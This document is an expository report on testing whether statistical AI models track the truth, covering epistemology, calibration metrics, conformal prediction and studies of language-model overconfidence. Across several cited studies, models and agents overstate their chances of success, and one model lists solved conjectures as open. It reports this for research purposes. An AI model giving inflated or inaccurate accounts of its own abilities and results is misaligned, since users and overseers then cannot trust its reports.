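# How to Tell What a Learned Model Knows: Testing Whether Statistical AI Tracks the Truth

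## What would it mean for a statistical model to know something?

In artificial intelligence, a statistical model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns in data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, many medical risk scores and the language models behind chat assistants are examples. Such a system can give a correct output for two different reasons. The patterns in it may depend on the facts, so that different facts would have led to a different output, or a correlation in its data may have happened to hold in that case. Nobody can tell which from a single correct answer. The methods for telling them apart come from statistics, psychological testing and the philosophy of knowledge, and using them requires some knowledge of how engineers build these systems.

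### Fitting a model to examples

The simplest setting is labelled data. An engineer collects pairs (x, y), say emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and wants a function f that correctly labels unlabelled emails. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current systems, f consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each weight sets how much one unit's output counts towards the next unit's input. Training runs an example through the network, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. The largest networks have trillions of weights (Buijsman and Durán, 2024, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*), so nobody can follow the adjustments or easily read the resulting rule off the finished model.

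The training distribution is the population of cases from which the examples are drawn. The accuracy of f is the probability that f(x) = y for a pair (x, y) drawn at random from that population. Success on the training examples is a poor guide to accuracy, because a flexible enough function can fit anything. Grote, Genin and Sullivan give the extreme case in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. A deep network trained on white noise overfits, meaning that it fits its training sample very well but fails on new samples, because the noise contained nothing to learn.

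The usual safeguard is held-out data, cases that the engineer keeps back from training and uses only to test the finished model. With 1,000 such cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits to about 1.4 per cent the chance that the measured success rate will differ from the true accuracy by more than five percentage points. This guarantee no longer holds if the engineer uses the test results to choose the model. An engineer who tests twenty models on the same held-out set and keeps the best has selected partly for luck, so that model's score will tend to overstate its true accuracy.

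It also lapses if the model is used on a different population, a change called a distribution shift. Sometimes the world changes on its own, as when the Covid-19 virus mutated and many early symptoms lost their predictive value. Sometimes the model causes the shift, because people act on its forecasts. Buijsman and Durán discuss a network built to replace part of a climate model. It scored well on its test set but could not handle sea-surface warming of more than 4 kelvin, which was beyond anything in its training data. The test score was correct, but only for cooler oceans.

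### How a language model is built

A language model is a network fitted to text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network receives the preceding tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual token. A p of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6. After "The capital of Austria is", a network that puts most of its probability on "Vienna" gets a small penalty. Training puts facts into the weights because they help predict sentences. But the penalty measures agreement with the text, and the text includes novels, outdated pages and popular mistakes. Where people usually write something false, predicting the false continuation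 usually gives the lower penalty.

This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers train it further on sample conversations, then reward the outputs that human raters prefer or, for mathematics and code, those that an automatic checker accepts.

Many recent assistants also write out reasoning before the answer. The network predicts the answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can change the answer. The software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can lead to different reasoning and then to different answers. If an assistant searches the web before answering, its answer may depend more on a retrieved page than on the weights.

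### Three questions in one

Suppose somebody asks whether a language model knows that Elizabeth I died in 1603. They might be asking whether the weights store the date in some form, whatever the model outputs. They might be asking whether its outputs on such matters tend to be true. Or they might have seen the model give the date and want to know what they can conclude from that.

The answers can differ. A model may store the date but output a wrong one when the question is worded oddly. It may output 1603 but get half the other Tudor dates wrong. Even if it is right about nearly every monarch, a user with no source, no way to check and no record of its past answers has little reason to believe it. Testing storage requires experiments on the model's internals as well as its answers, while testing reliability requires many outputs and an independent record of the truth. How much a user can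 justifiably conclude depends on how much of that evidence they have.

### Reliability, validity and consistency

From here on, reliability means the tendency of a process to give true outputs over a stated range of cases. (According to process reliabilism, a theory in philosophy, whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it.) The range has to be stated because reliability can vary with it. The climate network, for example, was reliable below its 4 kelvin limit but not above it. Validity is how well evidence supports a particular inference. A score of 90 per cent on a history quiz may be good evidence that a model can answer similar questions but poor evidence that it can judge a historical argument. Consistency is giving the same answer when somebody repeats or rewords the question.

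Readers from educational or psychological testing will find the first of these definitions strange, because in their field reliability means roughly repeatability. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe it as the extent to which scores are consistent over replications of a measurement, and point out that bias can lower validity without affecting reliability. For example, a mathematics test full of long word problems will lower weak readers' scores by the same amount each time they take it.

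Engineers who study AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, have a third usage. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They deliberately separate all four from accuracy, because an agent can be consistent without being accurate. To measure how consistent outcomes are, they run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and compute (2p − 1)². Five successes in ten runs score 0, nine score 0.64, and ten score 1. An agent that fails all ten runs also scores 1, because its outcomes are perfectly consistent.

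Rabanser and colleagues' test of rewording has a different flaw. It divides accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, so a model that gains as many right answers as it loses gets a perfect score, even if many individual answers have changed. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability as they define it. This finding is about how dependably the models behave and doesn't show how often they are right.

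Consistency is still worth measuring, because it takes little effort and needs no answer key. If a model gives two incompatible answers to one question, at least one of them is false. But consistent answers can also be false, just as a stopped clock always shows the same time and is usually wrong.

### From the stopped clock to a test

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* recounts Bertrand Russell's 1948 version of the stopped-clock case. A person sees a clock that reads noon and correctly believes that it is noon, but the clock broke exactly twelve hours earlier. Although the belief is true and the person has good reason for it, it seems wrong to call it knowledge, because the clock's reading has no connection with the time.

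In 1981, Robert Nozick tried to state the missing connection. He proposed the sensitivity condition, which says that a person knows a claim by a certain method only if they would not believe it by that method if it were false. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the share of ill patients that a test detects.) A clock stopped at noon fails Nozick's condition because it would still read noon at one o'clock.

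To apply the condition to a model, we replace "believe" with "output". We then change the fact, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes this test for a classifier that labels birds. The model correctly labels a photograph of a gull over water, and we then replace the gull with a warbler but keep the water. If the label is still "gull", the model was responding to the water. We can test a language model that answers from a document in the same way, by changing the date in the document and asking again.

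Facts stored during training are harder to test. Nobody can change the year Elizabeth died, and doing so would not change the weights of a finished model. If she had died in 1604, the history books would have been different, and so would the training text. A researcher can imitate that difference by training a model on altered text, at some expense. As a less direct test, the researcher can ask the same question about many monarchs and see whether the answers vary as the dates do.

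Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the main reason is that it has absurd results. It implies that a man could know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon, since such a victim would also believe he was not one. A medical classifier raises a similar problem. Vandenburgh imagines a hacker who makes a healthy patient's chest X-ray identical to that of a patient with Covid. Any model that judges from the image alone must treat the two alike. It seems too much to require sensitivity on the claim that the image is genuine, since no such model could satisfy it.

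The condition also doesn't help with mathematics. 17 × 24 is 408 in every possible situation, so we can't check whether the model's answer would have been different if it weren't.

The safety condition, which Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard defend in different forms, reverses the requirement. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. The belief based on the clock fails this test too, because the person could easily have looked a few minutes later and been wrong. The forged X-ray does not make a belief unsafe unless forgeries are common. For mathematics, Pritchard would ask whether the method could easily have led to some other, false belief. We can test this in a model by changing the numbers, since one that has memorised 408 as the answer to 17 × 24 may get 17 × 26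 wrong.

To test for safety, a tester collects variations that the model could easily meet, such as other wordings, scanners or backgrounds. The tester then takes the cases where the model gives a particular output and counts how often that output is false. Cases where the model gives no answer do not count against it. A safety test therefore estimates how often a claim is false when the model outputs it, whereas a sensitivity test estimates how often the model outputs a claim when the claim is false. Both rates are averages over many cases, while the philosophers' conditions concern one belief at a time, but these rates are the closest measurable approximations to those conditions.

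The two rates can be far apart. Suppose the detector in Vandenburgh's example, which mistakes SARS for Covid, flags every patient with either disease and nobody else. In a hospital with one SARS patient for every thousand with Covid, about one positive result in a thousand is false. In a hospital with one for every four, one in five is false. The same model mislabels every SARS patient in both hospitals, but on Vandenburgh's account even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe in the second, because the patient could so easily have been one of those with SARS. Whether an output is safe therefore depends on where people use the model as well as on the model itself.

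The condition's weak point is the word "nearby", which a mathematical distance between inputs cannot define. An X-ray of a patient who stood a few centimetres to the left may differ in most of its pixels, while the hacker's forgery differs in none. Williamson grants that one may have to decide whether somebody knows something before one can decide whether their belief was safe. The condition's defenders also disagree on how strict to be. Williamson and Sosa allow no false belief in any close situation, while Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones. Anyone who tests a model has to make both choices openly, by listing the variations they expect in use and setting a pass mark, and a poor list makes the result less reliable.

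### Whether a model can literally know

None of these tests requires the model to have beliefs, but the traditional analysis of knowledge does. It defines knowledge as justified true belief, plus a condition that rules out beliefs that are true by luck, such as the correct time read from a stopped clock. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, hold that language models lack knowledge however well they perform, because they have no beliefs or justification and do not evaluate truth. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can acquire tacit knowledge, in the technical sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies.

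Whether a statistical model knows something depends largely on the definition of knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) worked out what five philosophical definitions would require of a language model and how to test for each. They found that the way researchers in language processing talk about knowledge has gaps and inconsistencies when compared with those definitions.

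*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on belief. Smolin and Wilder asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses and used that number to predict the rest. The predictions ordered the actual responses correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones.

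This is a good reason to use the word "belief" when predicting what a strong model will do. It is not evidence that the model's beliefs are true, since a model with a stable but mistaken estimate for every patient could do just as well. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief shifts as a model writes out its reasoning, so it can be more accurate to ascribe a belief to one run of the model than to the model in general.

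Ordinary speech often uses "know" in a less demanding sense. A teacher who wants to find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria counts the right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "lightweight" knowledge. It is too weak a standard here because it includes answers that are right by accident, as when a stopped clock shows the correct time.

In this report, a model knows something if, over a stated range of cases, its outputs about it are true, stay the same under changes that don't affect the fact, and change when the fact does. Knowledge in this sense comes in degrees and does not imply understanding or experience. A fact is "encoded" if the model's weights contain it, whether or not it appears in the output. The terms "justified" and "unjustified" apply only to people's belief in a model's output.

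## Does a model's confidence match how often it is right?

Nobody can check every answer a model gives, so it would help to know which ones to doubt. Most models can provide a number that indicates their confidence in an answer. An image classifier outputs a probability for each label, and a chat assistant will give a percentage if a user asks how sure it is. To test whether these numbers match how often the model is right, a tester needs a set of answers, the model's confidence in each, and a record of which were right.

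A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define this exactly in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: for every p from 0 to 1, answers given with confidence p are right with probability p. Of 100 answers given at 80 per cent confidence, for example, about 80 should be right. Like reliability, calibration holds over a stated range of cases, so a model may be calibrated on school chemistry but badly overconfident on tax law.

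### Measuring calibration

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so testers group them into bands, such as 50 to 59 per cent. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers in each band against the band's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If there are n answers, and n_b of them fall in band b, then

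ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The score depends on where the tester draws the confidence bands, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a wide band.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared gap between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

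Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the forecaster states p. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected penalty is

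q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), so the expected penalty is smallest when p = q. If q is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1. Other reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were |p − y|, an honest forecaster who stated 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42, while one who stated 1 would have only 0.30, so forecasters would score better by exaggerating their confidence.

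ECE is not a proper scoring rule. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. To see what a low ECE can hide, suppose four forecasters give the same answers to 100 questions but state different levels of confidence. Each is right on 45 of the 50 questions about familiar subjects and 25 of the 50 about unfamiliar ones.

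| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on familiar subjects, 50% on unfamiliar | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 99% on familiar subjects, 95% on unfamiliar | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 100% on every question | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The forecaster who always states 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The forecaster who states 99 and 95 per cent is far too confident, but someone with time to check only 50 answers could choose them just as well from those numbers as from the accurate 90 and 50 per cent.

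### One hundred open conjectures

Most test questions have published answers, which may be in a model's training data. To avoid this problem, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's forecasts on open problems. On 12 August 2026 they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model had to give itself at least a 50 per cent chance of proving or disproving each one in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be obscure and half fairly well known to specialists, so that the model would not pick only easy conjectures.

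The model gave each conjecture a probability between 0.50 and 0.99. It worked on all 100 until 1 September, using web search, computing tools and other copies of itself as researchers and reviewers. Every solution that counts has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, although some of these proofs assume known geometric results.

Khaitan and colleagues removed thirteen problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. The model had found two of these solutions itself while compiling the list, and the other six were in the literature, though it had listed five of those problems as open. Two more left out a condition from the original problem, and the model's answers were correct only because of the omission. Three had no clear true-or-false reading. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3 per cent, while its average forecast was 61.7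 per cent.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The calibration error follows from the last column, with each gap weighted by the number of problems in its band:

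ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 44.6 / 87 = 0.513

The choice of bands makes no difference here, because the forecasts are too high in all of them. The 87 forecasts add up to 53.67 expected solutions, compared with 9 actual solutions, and (53.67 − 9) / 87 is also 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 50 per cent for every problem would have scored 0.25. Forecasting 10.3 per cent, the share actually solved, would have scored 0.093, but nobody could have known that share in advance.

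Even so, the forecasts were in roughly the right order, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems that it had rated below 0.70 (5 per cent) and 6 of the other 26 (23 per cent). In every band of the table except the top one, which contains a single problem, the forecasts were too high by between 45 and 57 percentage points. Raising every forecast by a similar amount makes the probabilities wrong but largely preserves their order. A mathematician could therefore have used these forecasts to choose where to start, but not to plan for the number of solutions, because they implied around 54 and the model found 9.

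Khaitan and colleagues suggest that the forecasts carried a signal because high ones often went to problems with a structure the model could exploit. They attribute the error to the model repeatedly treating a plausible reduction as a full proof. For example, the problem given a 90 per cent forecast reduced to a set of inequalities that the model never proved.

The evidence for the ranking is much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. Five of the nine successes came from two groups of linked conjectures, and the model solved each group with a single line of argument. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95 per cent interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). Among the better-known conjectures, the model solved only one, to which it had given the lowest forecast allowed. The study also does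 not report how much effort went into each problem, so the model may have solved more of the problems it gave high forecasts partly because it spent more effort on them. By contrast, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate, 5.5 to 18.5 per cent, is far below 61.7 per cent.

It is unclear how far this overconfidence extends, because the test covered one model in one branch of mathematics, and the model chose the problems itself. Choosing problems for their high forecasts tends to pick out overestimates, so the gap might be smaller on someone else's list. It would still be a calibration failure, since a calibrated forecaster's high forecasts come true as often as stated. The list also excluded every conjecture that the model rated below 50 per cent, so nobody knows whether it is better at recognising hopeless ones.

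### Other models and easier questions

The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam. The models' average confidence was 88 per cent, and their average accuracy was 79 per cent. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, but nearly all were underconfident on the science questions.

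Michael and colleagues built one of the six sets, LifeEval, to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the real probability was 9.6 per cent. For the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 per cent.

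Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a test with enough easy ones can make an overconfident model look calibrated.

Models also differ a great deal on LifeEval, where the correlation between stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94 for the five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. This is evidence against the claim in the position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. LifeEval does make the job easier than usual, though, because the question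 itself shows how hard it is, and a model can see that one year is a narrower target than twenty without any insight into its own ignorance.

A model has fewer such clues when it forecasts its own success at a task, and the results look more like those for the conjectures. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested was overconfident about 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some AI agents predicted they would succeed 77 per cent of the time but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Estimates in that study were best calibrated when the prompt told the agents to look for bugs.

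*Blind Spots* (2026) reports the hard–easy effect in tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. On one benchmark, the models' forecasts of their own success were 13 to 38 percentage points too high. On a harder one, the models lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell, and the gaps grew to between 15 and 41 points.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of famous books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The best Brier score was 0.103, which Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared, although Gemini was right more often (83 per cent against 76). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per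 question scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 per cent confidence. This is partly an artefact of the comparison, because the guesser scores well by being predictably wrong. A model that is right 67 per cent of the time and always states 67 per cent confidence would score 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1 has that accuracy but scored 0.191, so its stated confidence carried information. Of the five, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly scored worse than they would have by stating their own accuracy every time.

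On some tasks, confidence also carries no useful information. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match the answers to the writers, a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The boy had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 got 23 per cent of the matches right, with an average confidence of 88 per cent.

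Across four versions of the task, confidence was positively correlated with correctness in only one model, Claude Fable 5, and only weakly (0.12). The correlation was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, so somebody who checked only their less confident answers would have been checking the ones more likely to be right.

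GPT-5.6 Sol behaved like the forecaster who always states 70 per cent. In the plain version of the task, its average confidence (64 per cent) was close to its accuracy (63 per cent), but its confidence was no guide to which matches were right. Lee used only three texts, all on one topic, and chose them because they run against stereotype. A misleading cue can both raise a model's confidence and lead it to the wrong answer, so negative correlations between confidence and accuracy are less surprising here than on ordinary questions. The study shows that confidence can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

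All these figures measure confidence that a model states in words. A tester with access to the model's output probabilities can instead use the probability it gives its answer, which often differs from its stated confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several confidence signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Output probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst, and calibration was better in English than in the other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for output probabilities on exam questions in African languages, while in English the two errors were about equal.

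Michael and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probability a model gave its answer, in the three models where they could compare the two. Their models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and once that reasoning names an answer, the probability of repeating it is high whether or not it is right.

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a question with a proposed answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The stated probability averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. A user can paste a model's answer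 into a new conversation and ask about it there, which made the confidence better calibrated in the experiments.

Developers could spare users some of this testing by publishing calibration figures, but they rarely do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

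### Correcting the numbers

Engineers can often reduce overconfidence without retraining the model. The best-known method, temperature scaling, dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues found that deep image classifiers had become more accurate than older networks but worse calibrated. A classifier first computes a raw score z_k for each label k and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before that step:

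p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 1 nothing changes. A larger T makes the probabilities more even. For example, raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 per cent with T = 1, and 63, 23 and 14 per cent with T = 2. The label with the highest score still gets the highest probability, so accuracy can't change. The engineer picks the T that gives the lowest average −log p penalty on held-out data.

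Adjusting this one number was often enough to calibrate a model. For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. More flexible corrections, with thousands of adjustable numbers, overfitted the held-out data and made calibration worse.

Temperature scaling requires the raw scores, which many commercial assistants don't reveal. An older method, histogram binning, works with any kind of confidence. It replaces each forecast with the success rate of earlier forecasts in the same band. For the conjectures, two bands would be enough: forecasts below 0.70 become 5 per cent and the rest become 23 per cent. The Brier score then falls from 0.351 to 0.086. But stating 10.3 per cent for every problem scores 0.093, so nearly all of the improvement comes from lowering the forecasts overall and very little from the model's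 ranking of the problems. Even 0.086 is too optimistic, because the same 87 problems are used to set the correction and to test it.

Both methods assume that future cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. For example, a correction learned from conjectures the model chose might be far too severe for routine exercises.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction leaves the model's probabilities as they are and uses them to build a set of possible answers. The user chooses an error rate α, and the method guarantees that the set will contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure:

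1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a bird classifier has nine such cases and the user accepts an error rate of 20 per cent. The classifier gave the true labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.65, 0.52, 0.40 and 0.15, so the scores are 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.85. The position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60, so each set will contain every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If a new photograph gets 0.55 for gull, 0.41 for tern and 0.04 for warbler, the set is {gull, tern}, while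 a photograph that gets 0.93 for gull has the set {gull}.

To prove this, we rank the new case's score, computed with its unknown true label, together with the nine others. If all ten cases come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is among the lowest eight, and the chance of that is 8 in 10.

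The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but a useless model will produce large sets that give the user little information. The argument does require the ten cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the new case must have no special status among the others. Independent random draws from one population meet this requirement.

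Even when conformal prediction's guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all cases. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts this with the stronger requirement that the prediction sets contain the right answer equally often for every kind of case, which the standard procedure does not ensure. A diagnostic system with 90 per cent coverage could leave the right diagnosis out of its set for every patient with a rare disease, if it included the right one for enough patients with common diseases.

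A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the bird classifier's nine photographs come from sunny days and the new ones from a foggy harbour, the new scores will tend to be higher, and more than 20 per cent of the sets will miss the true label. According to *C-GRPO* (2026), the coverage guarantee can fall by at most the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any one event. At a distance of 0.3, for example, a 90 per cent guarantee could fall to 60 per cent. Estimating that distance requires data from the new population.

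Coverage can fall short even when the cases stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained models fixed and changed only the temperature (the T above) and the numerical precision of the weights, which companies often reduce to save memory. They tested eight small language models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark with a coverage target of 90 per cent. When the cut-off came from the same settings as the test, the sets contained the right answer 90.2 per cent of the time. When it came from other settings, coverage averaged 63.9 per cent and was 50.8 per cent in the worst case.

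Most of the failures occurred at low temperatures. A low temperature pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a right answer that was the model's second choice can drop below a cut-off that the engineers set at a higher temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser show that engineers can restore the guarantee by computing a cut-off for each combination of settings and using the most permissive one. This makes the sets larger, and the guarantee covers only the settings that the engineers included.

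## Why do language models answer confidently when they do not know?

Most of the overconfident models in the previous section were assistants, which have gone through post-training. Base models, which have not, are often better calibrated. Their confidence can match their accuracy even on open-ended questions, although nobody trains them for that. But even a well-calibrated base model can produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. An explanation has to cover both the training on text that produces these falsehoods and the later training and testing that allow them to persist.

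### Calibration over meanings

A token's probability is a poor measure of confidence in an open-ended answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might output "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", which splits the answer's probability among the wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured confidence in an answer's meaning instead in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). For each question, they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They grouped the answers by meaning, using text matching for most mathematics answers and another language model for the rest.

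The model's semantic confidence is the largest group's share of the 50 answers. If 35 answers mean Canberra, 12 mean Sydney and 3 mean Melbourne, its semantic confidence is 70 per cent. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the reference answer, and it is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often it is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 such tests on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they gave one word or a full sentence. Small models were less accurate than large ones but about as well calibrated.

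The proposed explanation is that a miscalibrated model leaves an easy reduction in its training penalty. Suppose a model has 70 per cent semantic confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them. Scaling down every answer in the largest group, until the group's total probability is 0.6, would lower the average penalty for choosing the wrong group:

before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

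after: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its penalty. They then assume that training finds any improvement the network can easily learn. This assumption is plausible but only partly proved.

The adjustment is easy only if the network can estimate, before its first token, how its answers would divide among different meanings. This is feasible for a question about a capital city but much harder for a long calculation, where the result depends on reasoning the network has not yet written. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, how a base model's own answers would divide. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

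The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It also predicts that post-training on rewards or preferences can break calibration, because it replaces the −log p penalty, and that written reasoning can break it too. The experiments broadly agree with all three predictions. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training on sample conversations but became much worse after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

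Base models, by contrast, became underconfident in mathematics when they used written reasoning. On school problems, the largest group of answers was almost always right, but it often held far fewer than all 50. Reasoning therefore does not explain overconfidence in base models. Preference training more likely explains the overconfidence of assistants, although the comparison that best isolates its effect comes from a single model family.

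A related method, semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, uses the same kind of groups to detect answers that a model may have invented. If group k contains a share p_k of the answers, then

semantic entropy = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

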